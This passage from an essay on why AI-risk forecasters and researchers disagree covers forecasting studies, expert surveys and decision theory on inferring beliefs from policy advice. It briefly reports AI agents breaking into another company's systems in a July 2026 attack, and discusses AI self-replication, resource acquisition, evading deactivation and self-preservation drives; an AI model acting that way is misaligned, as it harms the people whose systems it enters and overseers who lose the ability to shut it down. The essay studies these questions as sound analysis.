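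### The evidence since 2023

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the kind of real-world event that the sceptics said they would take more seriously than theory. It shows that AI agents can break into another company's systems when their developer has failed to contain them. But a yes to the METR question would require an evaluator to conclude that models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The attack makes that conclusion more plausible but doesn't establish it.

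People have also drawn opposite lessons from the attack. A sceptic with the alias James anticipated this kind of dispute in 2023, writing that models might have the three abilities only in a very weak form, that the question did not require them to harm anyone, and that a yes answer would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some concerned participants said a yes answer would make them less worried, because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time.

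The study's published forecasts end in May 2023, so they don't show whether the attack or anything else has since changed the participants' minds. If evaluators found all three abilities, the median sceptic expected to move to 1%, ten times the original forecast, and the median concerned participant expected to be at 25%. The groups would still be 24 points apart, even after a clear positive answer to their best shared question.

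### Closer forecasts over a thousand years

The groups were much closer when they considered a longer period and a wider range of bad outcomes. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about extinction caused by AI, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale. These are the median forecasts that at least one of them would happen:

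| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Whole period | 40% | 30% |

(The rows don't add up exactly because each figure is a separate median.)

Much of the disagreement about catastrophe this century therefore seems to be about when things will go wrong. Someone who expects the danger in the 23rd century has less reason to support an emergency halt now than someone who expects it in the 2030s, even if they agree about the total risk.

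The two groups also agree less than the last row suggests. More than three-quarters of the concerned participants gave a lower chance of avoiding all the bad outcomes than the median sceptic did. Two people could also give the same total when one mainly fears that people will misuse AI and make others miserable, and the other mainly fears that nobody will be left.

Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned. They disagreed about what would follow. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom said it would never happen.

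The sceptics gave several reasons for such a long delay. Some important tasks might still need people, as has happened with self-driving cars. Robots might improve more slowly than software, and AI needs some way to act in the physical world to take control of it. People might also decide not to use powerful AI widely, or find it too expensive. The median sceptic thought there was about a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the median concerned participant.

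These answers suggest that a strategy table with an axis for the arrival of human-level AI might leave out much of this dispute. The table would also need to show how long AI takes to go from doing most cognitive work to having more power than people, and whether people could stop it in the meantime.

The dates are hard to interpret, though. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, a reader asked whether AI would count as having displaced humans if people chose to follow AI advisers that truly represented their interests. The reader also found the focus on extinction confusing, because they thought extremely bad outcomes were about five times as likely. The study partly addresses this second concern. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still 32% and 1%, so the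 dispute isn't only about whether a few people would survive.

### Different starting points

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it would be extraordinary for AI to wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned participants thought it would be extraordinary for humans to survive alongside something much smarter, since the arrival of humans had led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents.

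A concerned participant with the alias Teshi noticed that the groups also estimated the risk differently. Sceptics tended to list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and then multiply their probabilities, which can make extinction look unlikely. People in Teshi's group listed the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive, which can make survival look unlikely.

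An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect can be. If one forecaster thinks extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 25% chance, the risk is 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. If another thinks survival requires five independent successes, each with a 95% chance, the chance of survival is 0.95⁵, or about 77%, which leaves a 23% risk of extinction. These results are close to the groups' actual medians. The second forecaster's risk estimate is more than 200 times as high as the first's, despite optimism about every step.

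This difference could be hard to find on a map that lists beliefs one at a time. The two forecasters could discuss any single step without discovering that one sees safety as the default and the other as something that has to be achieved. They could make progress by agreeing on one list of events and checking whether the steps are independent.

People who forecast a low risk can still be worried about it. One sceptical participant wrote, in a comment quoted on Astral Codex Ten, that the sceptics broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% was "frighteningly high".

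### A joint text by two opposed teams

The teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* tried a less formal kind of collaboration. In July 2025, Thomas Larsen from the first team, Sayash Kapoor from the second, and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then brought more of the two teams together and drafted an article based on his conversations with them. The others revised it, and Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

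They all thought it possible that by 2027 or 2028, AI would match or beat human experts on every test of ability cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. None of them would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. So neither result would be much evidence about which team was right.

The two teams can also interpret the same test result differently, which lets both keep their forecasts when a model does well on another benchmark. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of these tests measure real work poorly, so a model could get a superhuman score in programming without being able to replace programmers. The *AI 2027* team agrees that there is a gap between tests and real work but thinks it is smaller, and treats some tests of AI research ability as important evidence of how soon AI could automate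 that research.

The workshop and the institute's study failed to find a decisive near-term question for different reasons. The institute's participants often disagreed about what would happen by 2030, but the answers wouldn't have settled their dispute about 2100. The workshop's two teams mostly agreed about the next few years, partly because even the *AI 2027* team didn't expect strong AGI until 2030 or later. Between April and November 2025, the three members of that team had pushed their median dates back by two to four years. They attributed the change to events and a better forecasting model, not to the discussions.

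A promising crux in the essay is whether AI can take over AI research and then improve itself rapidly, as the *AI 2027* team expects. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and other outside limits to hold progress back, but accept that they are more likely to be wrong about AI in general if it improves itself this way.

To use this as a crux, the teams would need to agree on what counts. One reader of the essay asked whether the *AI 2027* team would consider it enough to start a rapid takeoff if AI did 60% to 70% of AI research tasks by 2027 while people still supplied the new ideas. The reader also wanted each side to name the evidence from the next two or three years that would most change its view. The essay doesn't give such a list, although it says the collaborators were still working on measures that could distinguish their two futures.

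They had more success finding policies they could all support. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test advanced models, and governments to hire people who understand AI. They oppose giving current AI autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They disagree about whether rapid progress inside a company is likely, but they think it would be dangerous if the company kept it secret.

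A legislator could act on these recommendations without knowing which team is right. But the list leaves out the most divisive proposals, such as a moratorium or limits on who can obtain powerful AI. By July 2026, the *AI 2027* team was recommending that the United States and China slow AI down together, which goes far beyond anything in the joint text. The teams agreed about the next few years and about some sensible precautions, but they still had no shared plan.

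### Why the gap stayed open

Participants in the institute's study got little new evidence to argue about, so the study doesn't show that argument is useless. In psychology, opponents usually run an experiment together and see the result, but even then they don't always change their minds. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars about their own collaborations. About 34% reported that someone had updated their beliefs, 24% reported no updating, and 41% gave more complicated answers. Some in the last group said they had learned when each side's theory holds. The AI forecasters designed their tests in 2023, but most of the results won't arrive until 2030, so by psychology's standards their collaboration is only half finished.

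They may also have chosen the wrong questions. For example, both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek resources and avoid shutdown, but a question about four published demonstrations of this had no value to the median person in either group. One participant said the answer would depend entirely on who was judging. The institute also asked about each event separately, so the study can't show whether a forecaster who would barely react to one warning sign would react strongly to three.

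Better questions might therefore explain more than 5% of the gap. But even the best question will look unimportant in advance to someone who puts the risk at 0.1%, so the real test is how people respond when something they considered unlikely happens.

Rosenberg and colleagues think worldviews are part of the explanation, and the groups' different starting points support this. However, they didn't measure worldviews separately from views about AI, so "worldview" risks becoming a label for whatever remains unexplained. The institute has suggested a better test, which is to check whether the same people also differ in how far they trust long theoretical arguments about subjects other than AI. If they do, that would be evidence of a general habit of reasoning, but if the sceptics accept such arguments elsewhere, the cause is more likely to be specific to AI.

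Some reasons for the disagreement may never have come up in the discussions. The institute mentions motivated reasoning and social pressures, and noticed possible differences in personality. It might be socially difficult for a participant to stop worrying about AI when all their friends and colleagues worry about it, or for a superforecaster known for calm judgement to start worrying. The institute asked participants to explain their forecasts, so it could only record reasons they knew about and were willing to give.

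## Surveys that link researchers' beliefs to the policies they favour

The Forecasting Research Institute's 22 participants explained their reasoning at length, but they were too few to show how common that reasoning is. A survey loses most of that detail but covers far more people. If beliefs about AI determine what people recommend, researchers who think AI will be hard to control should be more likely to want to slow it down than researchers who don't. If there is no such pattern, a crux map based on that belief may describe hardly anyone beyond a few well-known people.

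To link a belief to a policy, a survey has to ask the same people about both and compare each person's answers, because totals for the whole group aren't enough. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, describe a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Of these members, 76% thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI, and 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI. These totals don't show whether the two views are linked. If the views were unrelated, about 59% of the members would still have held both (0.76 × 0.77), and the totals are compatible with any overlap from 53% to 76%.

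The survey should ideally measure values too. Someone who cares a great deal about liberty may both doubt that AI is dangerous and oppose regulating it. Without a question about liberty, we might wrongly attribute their opposition entirely to their doubt.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field asked respondents about both their beliefs and how soon they wanted AGI, which he defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded.

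Field took his statements from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had held with AI experts. He used the language model Claude to extract their objections to AI safety, then turned the main ones into nine statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement (shortened) | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
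| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
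| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The answers formed two clusters. People in the first, which Field calls "AI as a controllable tool", tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expected drives such as self-preservation to emerge and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

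Field also asked when we should build AGI. Respondents could choose never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. Those who wanted it soon rated the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs 3.4 on average, while those who would never build it rated it 1.8. The gap is about 1.2 standard deviations of all the answers to the statement, which is large for an opinion survey. It fits the idea that beliefs about control influence what people recommend.

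The clusters are weaker evidence for that idea. Field includes a preference for getting AGI sooner in the "tool" view, so we can't use that view to explain the preference. Some of the statements are also close to recommendations. Agreeing that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about" expresses a view about priorities as well as dates. The off-switch statement is easier to separate from policy, because a person could believe that we can always turn AI off and still want to build it slowly.

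The groups are also smaller than the headline figure suggests. Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry, 9.3% were safety researchers and 8.1% were something else. Those percentages fit 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86. The total is presumably below the headline figure because some respondents dropped out before the question about their work. The column for safety researchers therefore seems to describe seven or eight people, most of whom came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's study.

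Field's figures for how much the experts knew about AI safety also need correcting. According to his abstract, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AIs with different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. In the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

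People who knew more about the idea were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so either answer accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. It is at least as plausible that some people read more of the research because they already worry about AI.

### What the larger surveys compare

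AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* has many more respondents. AI Impacts, a research project that has run such surveys since 2016, published the latest results in September 2026, but the researchers answered in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports a response rate of about 10%, as in Field's survey. The median researcher gave a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. When AI Impacts asked what pace of global development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

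Portfolio gives these totals separately and doesn't show which pace the most worried researchers preferred. But the totals do show that a 10% risk can't be the point at which every researcher starts to favour slowing down. If 51% of researchers put the risk at 10% or more and only 34% want a slower pace, at least 17% see a risk that high and don't want to slow down. That is a third or more of those who see such a risk, and the share would be two-thirds if the two answers were unrelated.

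Changes over time also suggest a loose connection. The median estimate of the risk doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, while the share who preferred a slower pace barely moved, from 35% to 34%. Within that share, however, support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5% to 9%. The doubling probably exaggerates the shift in opinion, because people like to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%. The average estimate rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and the two rounds had different samples.

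O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) compared researchers' belief that AGI is inevitable with how fast they wanted AI developed. In their survey of 4,260 AI researchers in the summer of 2024, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable and 24% disagreed. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about 40% did not. Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were "much more likely" to want the fastest possible development, a difference that O'Donovan and colleagues call statistically significant. In groups of this size, a gap of about 3.5 percentage points would be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show that the difference is large.

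Here, believing that AGI is inevitable went with wanting to speed up, although taking AGI seriously is often the first step in an argument for slowing down. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, but few did (5%, compared with 1% of the others). In Field's survey, the safety researchers were the group most confident that existing methods can produce AGI, and most of them wanted to build it "eventually, but not soon". Believing in AGI seems to raise the stakes for both enthusiasts and worriers. Whether it makes someone want to hurry probably depends on what they expect AGI to do, and Tech Brew notes that the believers in inevitable AGI were also more likely to think the benefits of AI exceed the risks.

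O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and others, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both the risks and the benefits of AI as high. A question about risk alone would group these people with the pessimists, even though they may have strong reasons to continue developing AI. Bao's team also asked about political ideology, deference to scientific authority and news habits, but used the answers to explain how people see the risks and benefits, not how those views lead them to favour a policy.

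*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center report (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), found that experts and the public both worry about too little regulation, despite very different expectations of AI. Among experts, 76% thought AI would benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and 73% expected it to improve how people do their jobs, compared with 23%. So optimism about AI doesn't have to come with opposition to rules. These figures only compare the two groups, however, and within each group the optimists might still be the people who want less regulation.

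The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel measures beliefs better than it connects them to policies. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in the panel's spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the public said 2037. These forecasts come without policy recommendations to compare them with.

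Two smaller studies are more recent. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers at leading companies and universities. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but the researchers suggested different remedies, and some argued that particular remedies would be worse than the problem. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers. Nearly 40% wanted to slow down the most advanced AI, and 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that self-improving AI would be a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. These are separate totals, so they don't show how many researchers held both views.

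### Which way the influence runs

Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that the belief leads people to favour the policy, because they may instead adopt beliefs that support a policy they already favour. A researcher who wants to keep building powerful models has a motive to believe that we can always turn them off, and a campaigner for a ban has a motive to doubt it. Either of them, if proved wrong, might just look for another argument for the same policy. The UCL survey is particularly open to this objection, because "AGI is inevitable" is a convenient belief for anyone who wants to build it quickly, since there seems to be less point in holding back if AGI is coming anyway.

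A person's field, employer or general optimism might also cause both answers. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the UCL survey, lists differences between "optimist" and "pessimist" researchers among its main findings. In Field's survey, profession is an obvious possible cause, since safety researchers were both unusually doubtful about the off switch and unusually cautious about speed.

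Field's averages allow a rough check of whether profession alone explains the gap. If it did, the people who would never build AGI would average 1.8 on the off switch only if about two-thirds of them were safety researchers and the rest were typical academics or industry staff. But there were only about eight safety researchers, and most of them chose "eventually, but not soon". Profession alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap, unless the "never" group was tiny. The check can't rule out reverse causation or the effect of differences between people in the same profession.

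An experiment can do better, and Field ran one. He randomly assigned each respondent one of four readings, then asked them to rate the nine statements again. One was by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, one by the computer scientist Bill Joy and one from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article about AI that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. If a reading had changed people's beliefs about control, Field could have checked whether their preferred speed changed too.

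The readings barely changed participants' views, and Field considered the slight trend towards more concern too small to attribute to them. He takes this to mean that the two worldviews are robust. It may also mean that a few minutes of reading is a weak treatment, or that 87 people divided among four texts were too few to reveal a small effect. In any case, the experiment doesn't show what people would recommend if they did change their minds.

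People who reply to surveys are also a selected group. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) is an extreme example. People who came to a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median chance of about 50% that AI would cause extinction or something similar, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Changes in the question and the two years between the surveys explain part of the gap, but people who attend such an event are probably more worried than most.

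Selection can even create a correlation. Suppose half of all researchers are worried about AI, half want to slow it down, and the two opinions are unrelated. Researchers who belong to a recognisable camp (worried and in favour of slowing down, or unworried and against it) are keen to be heard, so 15% of them reply, compared with 5% of everyone else. The overall response rate is 10%, the same as in Field's survey and AI Impacts'. Among those who reply, 75% of the worried want to slow down, compared with 25% of the unworried. Among all researchers, the figure is 50% for both groups. Field separated his respondents by profession to reduce selection bias, but that wouldn't remove this effect if it occurs within each profession.

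### A survey that would settle more

The easiest improvement would be to compare answers that AI Impacts already has. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, everyone who completed the 2023 survey answered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction. AI Impacts could therefore tabulate preferred pace by estimated risk for everyone who also answered the question about pace. The table should show the full range of estimates, because researchers' advice could change at any level of risk. If most researchers changed their advice at a risk of about 30%, a table that only separated people above and below 5% would hide most of the effect.

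Researchers running a new survey should ask about specific policies, because "slower" could mean a moratorium, a licensing system or a voluntary delay by one company. They should also ask whether respondents think each policy would work, and measure how much weight respondents give to future generations, to liberty and to avoiding the worst outcome. Half the respondents should answer the policy questions first, and the other half the belief questions. If beliefs and policies match more closely in one order than in the other, some people are probably adjusting their second set of answers to fit the first. To learn how the results depend on who chose to respond, the researchers could take a random sample of the people who ignored the first invitation and pay them to take part.

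The survey should also ask each person what they would recommend if they learned that alignment was easy, or that it was hard. This question directly tests whether the belief is a crux, and none of these surveys reports asking it. People may predict their own reactions badly, so the survey team should give a random half of the respondents new evidence strong enough to change some estimates, then ask about policy again.

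That experiment would need many more people than Field had. If the evidence raised support for slowing down from 34% to 39%, the team would need about 1,450 people in each half, or 2,900 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. That is almost twice as many as in AI Impacts' latest survey. The team could also survey the same people again after a major event, such as the Hugging Face attack, and check whether those whose estimates had crossed their own stated threshold now gave different advice.

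## Why a recommendation does not reveal the belief behind it

Most people who publish plans have never answered a survey about the beliefs behind them, and we can't reliably infer those beliefs from their recommendations. The same recommendation can follow from several different sets of beliefs and values, a problem called underdetermination. For example, someone who wants a moratorium does not necessarily think AI will probably escape human control.

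### Many routes to the same advice

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and the retired admiral Mike Mullen. Prince Harry also signed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

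The text published with the statement lists concerns that people will become economically obsolete, that they will lose power, freedom, dignity or control, that national security will suffer, and that humanity might die out. A signature doesn't show which of these concerns led someone to sign. Two signatories could hold opposite beliefs about alignment. Someone who fears extinction may think that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, while someone who fears for people's jobs may expect employers to control it very well.

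The risk of war and the risk of concentrated power are separate reasons to support a moratorium. In the table of scenarios described earlier, Barnett and Scher of MIRI rate a halt as less likely to lead to war or to a permanent dictatorship than an American national project. A reader who thought alignment was easy could prefer the halt for either reason.

Opponents of a pause also have different reasons. Max Hodak, for example, worries about a surveillance state, and wolajacy worries about an AI winter. In 2023, more than 30,000 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Bristow and colleagues report that researchers who work on AI's present harms criticised the letter for focusing too much on speculative risks. Yet these researchers support many of the same policies as people who worry about uncontrollable AI.

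Limits on chip exports could also attract supporters with different aims. Someone who shares Leopold Aschenbrenner's aim of keeping the free world ahead of China could support them as a way to win the race. Someone who wants everybody to slow down could support them because inspectors would have fewer foreign data centres to find. The two would disagree if China offered to accept inspections in return for chips.

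### Why choices can't separate beliefs from values

Even if we knew what someone would choose from every possible set of options, we might not be able to work out their beliefs. Take two invented advisers, Ruth and Omar, who both go by expected value. Ruth uses the scores from the earlier table and thinks there is a 50% chance that alignment is hard. Omar puts the chance at only 20%, but he thinks that building AI in a world where alignment is hard would be much worse than Ruth does:

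| | Score if alignment is easy (both) | Ruth's score if it is hard | Omar's score if it is hard | Ruth's expected score | Omar's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | 0 | −120 | 50 | 56 |
| Regulated development | 92 | 25 | −20 | 58.5 | 69.6 |
| Pause | 80 | 40 | 40 | 60 | 72 |

If alignment is hard, pausing beats building by 40 points for Ruth and by 160 for Omar. Omar thinks hard alignment is less likely than Ruth does, which exactly offsets his larger gap, so they rank the three options the same way. The differences between Omar's expected scores are all 1.6 times Ruth's, so they also agree on the relative sizes of those differences. They would also rank a fourth option the same way, as long as Omar's scores for it followed the same pattern.

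The general rule is simple. Expected value depends only on the product of each state's probability and its utility. Give every state *s* any positive weight *w(s)*, multiply its probability by that weight, and divide the utility of every action in that state by the same weight. Let W be the sum of the new probabilities, which we divide by W so that they add up to 1. Then

[w(s) · p(s) / W] · [u(a,s) / w(s)] = p(s) · u(a,s) / W.

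Each product has changed only by the factor 1/W, which is the same for every action and state, so the ranking stays the same. Weights of 1.6 for "easy" and 0.4 for "hard" turn Ruth's probabilities into Omar's. They also make differences in the hard world four times as large relative to those in the easy world. (The table then subtracts 120 from all of Omar's scores in the hard world, which affects every option equally.)

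Economists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because how much someone values a result can depend on the state of the world. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed but may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But if money would be worth three times as much to her if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together, the same indifference implies a 75% chance.

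The statistician Leonard Savage, who developed a theory for inferring probabilities from choices, admitted in a letter that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along". The usual solution is to assume that utilities don't depend on the state of the world. A mapmaker who assumes that everyone finds an AI catastrophe equally bad makes a similar assumption, and would conclude that Omar must be about as pessimistic about alignment as Ruth.

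Bets about AI can also fail to reveal beliefs. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes a political expert who is sure that a candidate will win, but considers the result such a disaster that she wouldn't care about any money she won. Her bets would therefore be a misleading guide to her forecast. Likewise, someone who expects AI to kill everyone has no use for winnings that arrive afterwards, so we can infer little about a person's beliefs from their refusal to bet on extinction.

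A recommendation does rule out some beliefs if we can put limits on the values. Suppose we know that an unnecessary pause loses 20 points and a necessary one gains between 40 and 160. Anyone who prefers a pause to building must put the chance of hard alignment above about 11%. But we couldn't tell whether their estimate was 12% or 90%.

### A large disagreement that changes no policy

Two people with the same values but very different beliefs can also give the same advice. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, one sceptic wanted the same policy response whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%, explaining that both were clearly "too damn high".

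Those two figures are 24 points apart, slightly more than the gap between the groups' final median forecasts of an existential catastrophe (0.12% and 20%). But the difference isn't a policy crux for this sceptic.

Two people can disagree about how likely it is that a pause is necessary and still give the same advice. If an unnecessary pause does 20 points of harm, someone who puts the chance at 25% should favor pausing when a necessary pause would prevent more than 60 points of harm. Someone who puts it at 1% should favor pausing only when it would prevent more than 1,980. If both think a necessary pause would prevent 40 points of harm, neither should favor pausing, and if both think it would prevent 3,000, both should. Their forecasts lead to different advice only when the harm prevented is between 60 and 1,980 points.

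A policy's downside matters as much as the size of the disaster. If a safety audit loses 0.2 points when it is unnecessary and saves 40 when it is needed, it is worthwhile at any risk above 0.5%, so people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 25% should both want it. This may partly explain why the *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* teams could agree on audits and disclosure. The sceptic didn't name a policy, so we can't tell whether the sceptic would support a moratorium or had something less burdensome in mind.

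### Agreeing on a policy without agreeing why

Lawyers have long relied on this kind of agreement. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people accept a particular result, and perhaps a modest reason for it, without settling the deeper principles. People can vote for the same law protecting endangered species, some because they think we have duties to nature, some because losing species could destabilise ecosystems, and others because an obscure plant might contain a medicine. Sunstein thinks such agreements suit judges, who have to decide many cases quickly and keep working with colleagues whose basic commitments they reject.

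Charlotte Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to AI policy. They want researchers focused on near-term harms to cooperate with those focused on long-term harms when a problem is urgent and their underlying dispute looks unlikely to end soon. For example, both groups might want scientists to be more careful about publishing research that others could misuse, one because it worries about criminals and misinformation, and the other because it worries about the eventual open release of very advanced AI. Stix and Maas also suggest joint work on military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities secretly shape what people think. They believe a united community has more influence, and cite the scientists whose campaign against missile defences helped lead to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

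They acknowledge that such agreements have drawbacks. An agreement may suddenly break down because nobody has worked out its limits. Agreeing on a policy early may also end a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer a better one. And if the groups agree only on something vague, such as "responsible AI development", they may stop arguing about principles without gaining a policy that anyone can carry out.

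The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a fairly concrete prohibition, but its conditions for lifting the ban are vague, since it doesn't specify how many scientists make a "broad scientific consensus" or how to measure public support. Signatories who agree today could therefore disagree later about whether to lift it. If researchers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, those who feared losing control might be ready to proceed, while those who feared for jobs or dignity might not. A crux map of an alliance should record what would make each member leave, as well as what they all support.

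### Information that can separate them

The easiest way to tell Ruth and Omar apart is to ask each of them how likely it is that alignment is hard. Once Ruth answers 50% and Omar 20%, we can also infer something about their values from their recommendations. If an unnecessary pause loses 20 points, someone who answers 20% and prefers a pause must think a necessary one saves more than 80. Economists have preferred to infer beliefs from choices partly because people may not act on the beliefs they report. This is a fair worry with public figures, who may exaggerate a probability to make their advice more persuasive.

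We could also ask at what probability they would change their advice. If the only options were building and pausing, Ruth would switch at 33% and Omar at 11%, which shows that Omar sees more at stake. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) takes a similar approach, combining people's actual preferences with their preferences under an imagined set of probabilities. *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices* (Karni and Mongin, 2000) points out that this method relies on an arbitrary choice of imagined probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique answer. An interviewer should therefore try several sets and check that the answers are consistent.

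A more demanding version asks people to compare results across different worlds, such as a needless pause where alignment is easy and a necessary pause where it is hard. Nobody could face that choice, because nobody chooses how hard alignment is. Baccelli argues that a complete solution still requires preferences like these, that choices can't reveal, when people can't influence the events in question.

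Tsakas still uses only bets but adds an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake. Suppose the paralysed man has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug in a trial. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once that is settled she doesn't care whether he had the drug, so her bets on the drug can reveal what she believes about it. Suppose they show that she would think it 80% likely he had the drug if he recovered, and 40% likely if he didn't. Those figures average to the known 50% only if she puts his chance of recovery at 25%. A similar event for superintelligence would be hard to find, because its probability would have to be known and the bets would have to pay out even in a catastrophe.

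Conditional commitments are more practical. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban that would end only when there is both scientific consensus and public support. We would learn more if each signatory said what they would do if only one condition were met. A signatory who would lift the ban as soon as scientists agreed that superintelligence was controllable is probably worried mainly about control. One who would keep it until the public agreed has some other concern, perhaps about democracy or work. A public commitment made before the evidence arrives is also harder to abandon than an answer to a private survey.

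Watching how advice changes with evidence may not reveal the belief behind it. Suppose researchers run a test that gives a reassuring result 80% of the time if alignment is easy and 20% of the time if it is hard. After a reassuring result, Ruth's probability of hard alignment falls from 50% to 20%, and Omar's from 20% to about 6%. Both now recommend building. They would keep giving the same advice after any further evidence, as long as they agreed on how likely that evidence was in each world. But their forecasts of the test would differ, with Ruth giving a reassuring result a 50% chance and Omar 68%.

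Evidence can reveal how Ruth's and Omar's values differ if it leads them to the same probability. If both accepted an expert panel's estimate of 20%, Ruth would build and Omar would still pause. The economist Drèze applies a similar idea to a sailor planning to cross the Atlantic as a storm builds. The sailor can wait for an official forecast, which changes the chance of meeting the storm, or take on a crew, which makes him less likely to lose his mast. An observer can separate the sailor's probabilities from his values by seeing how he ranks bets under both possibilities. But Drèze warns that the conditions for a complete separation are unlikely to hold in most situations. In his example, the sailor and the observer both accept the weather office's probabilities, and there is no comparable authority on superintelligence.

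## Disagreements about words

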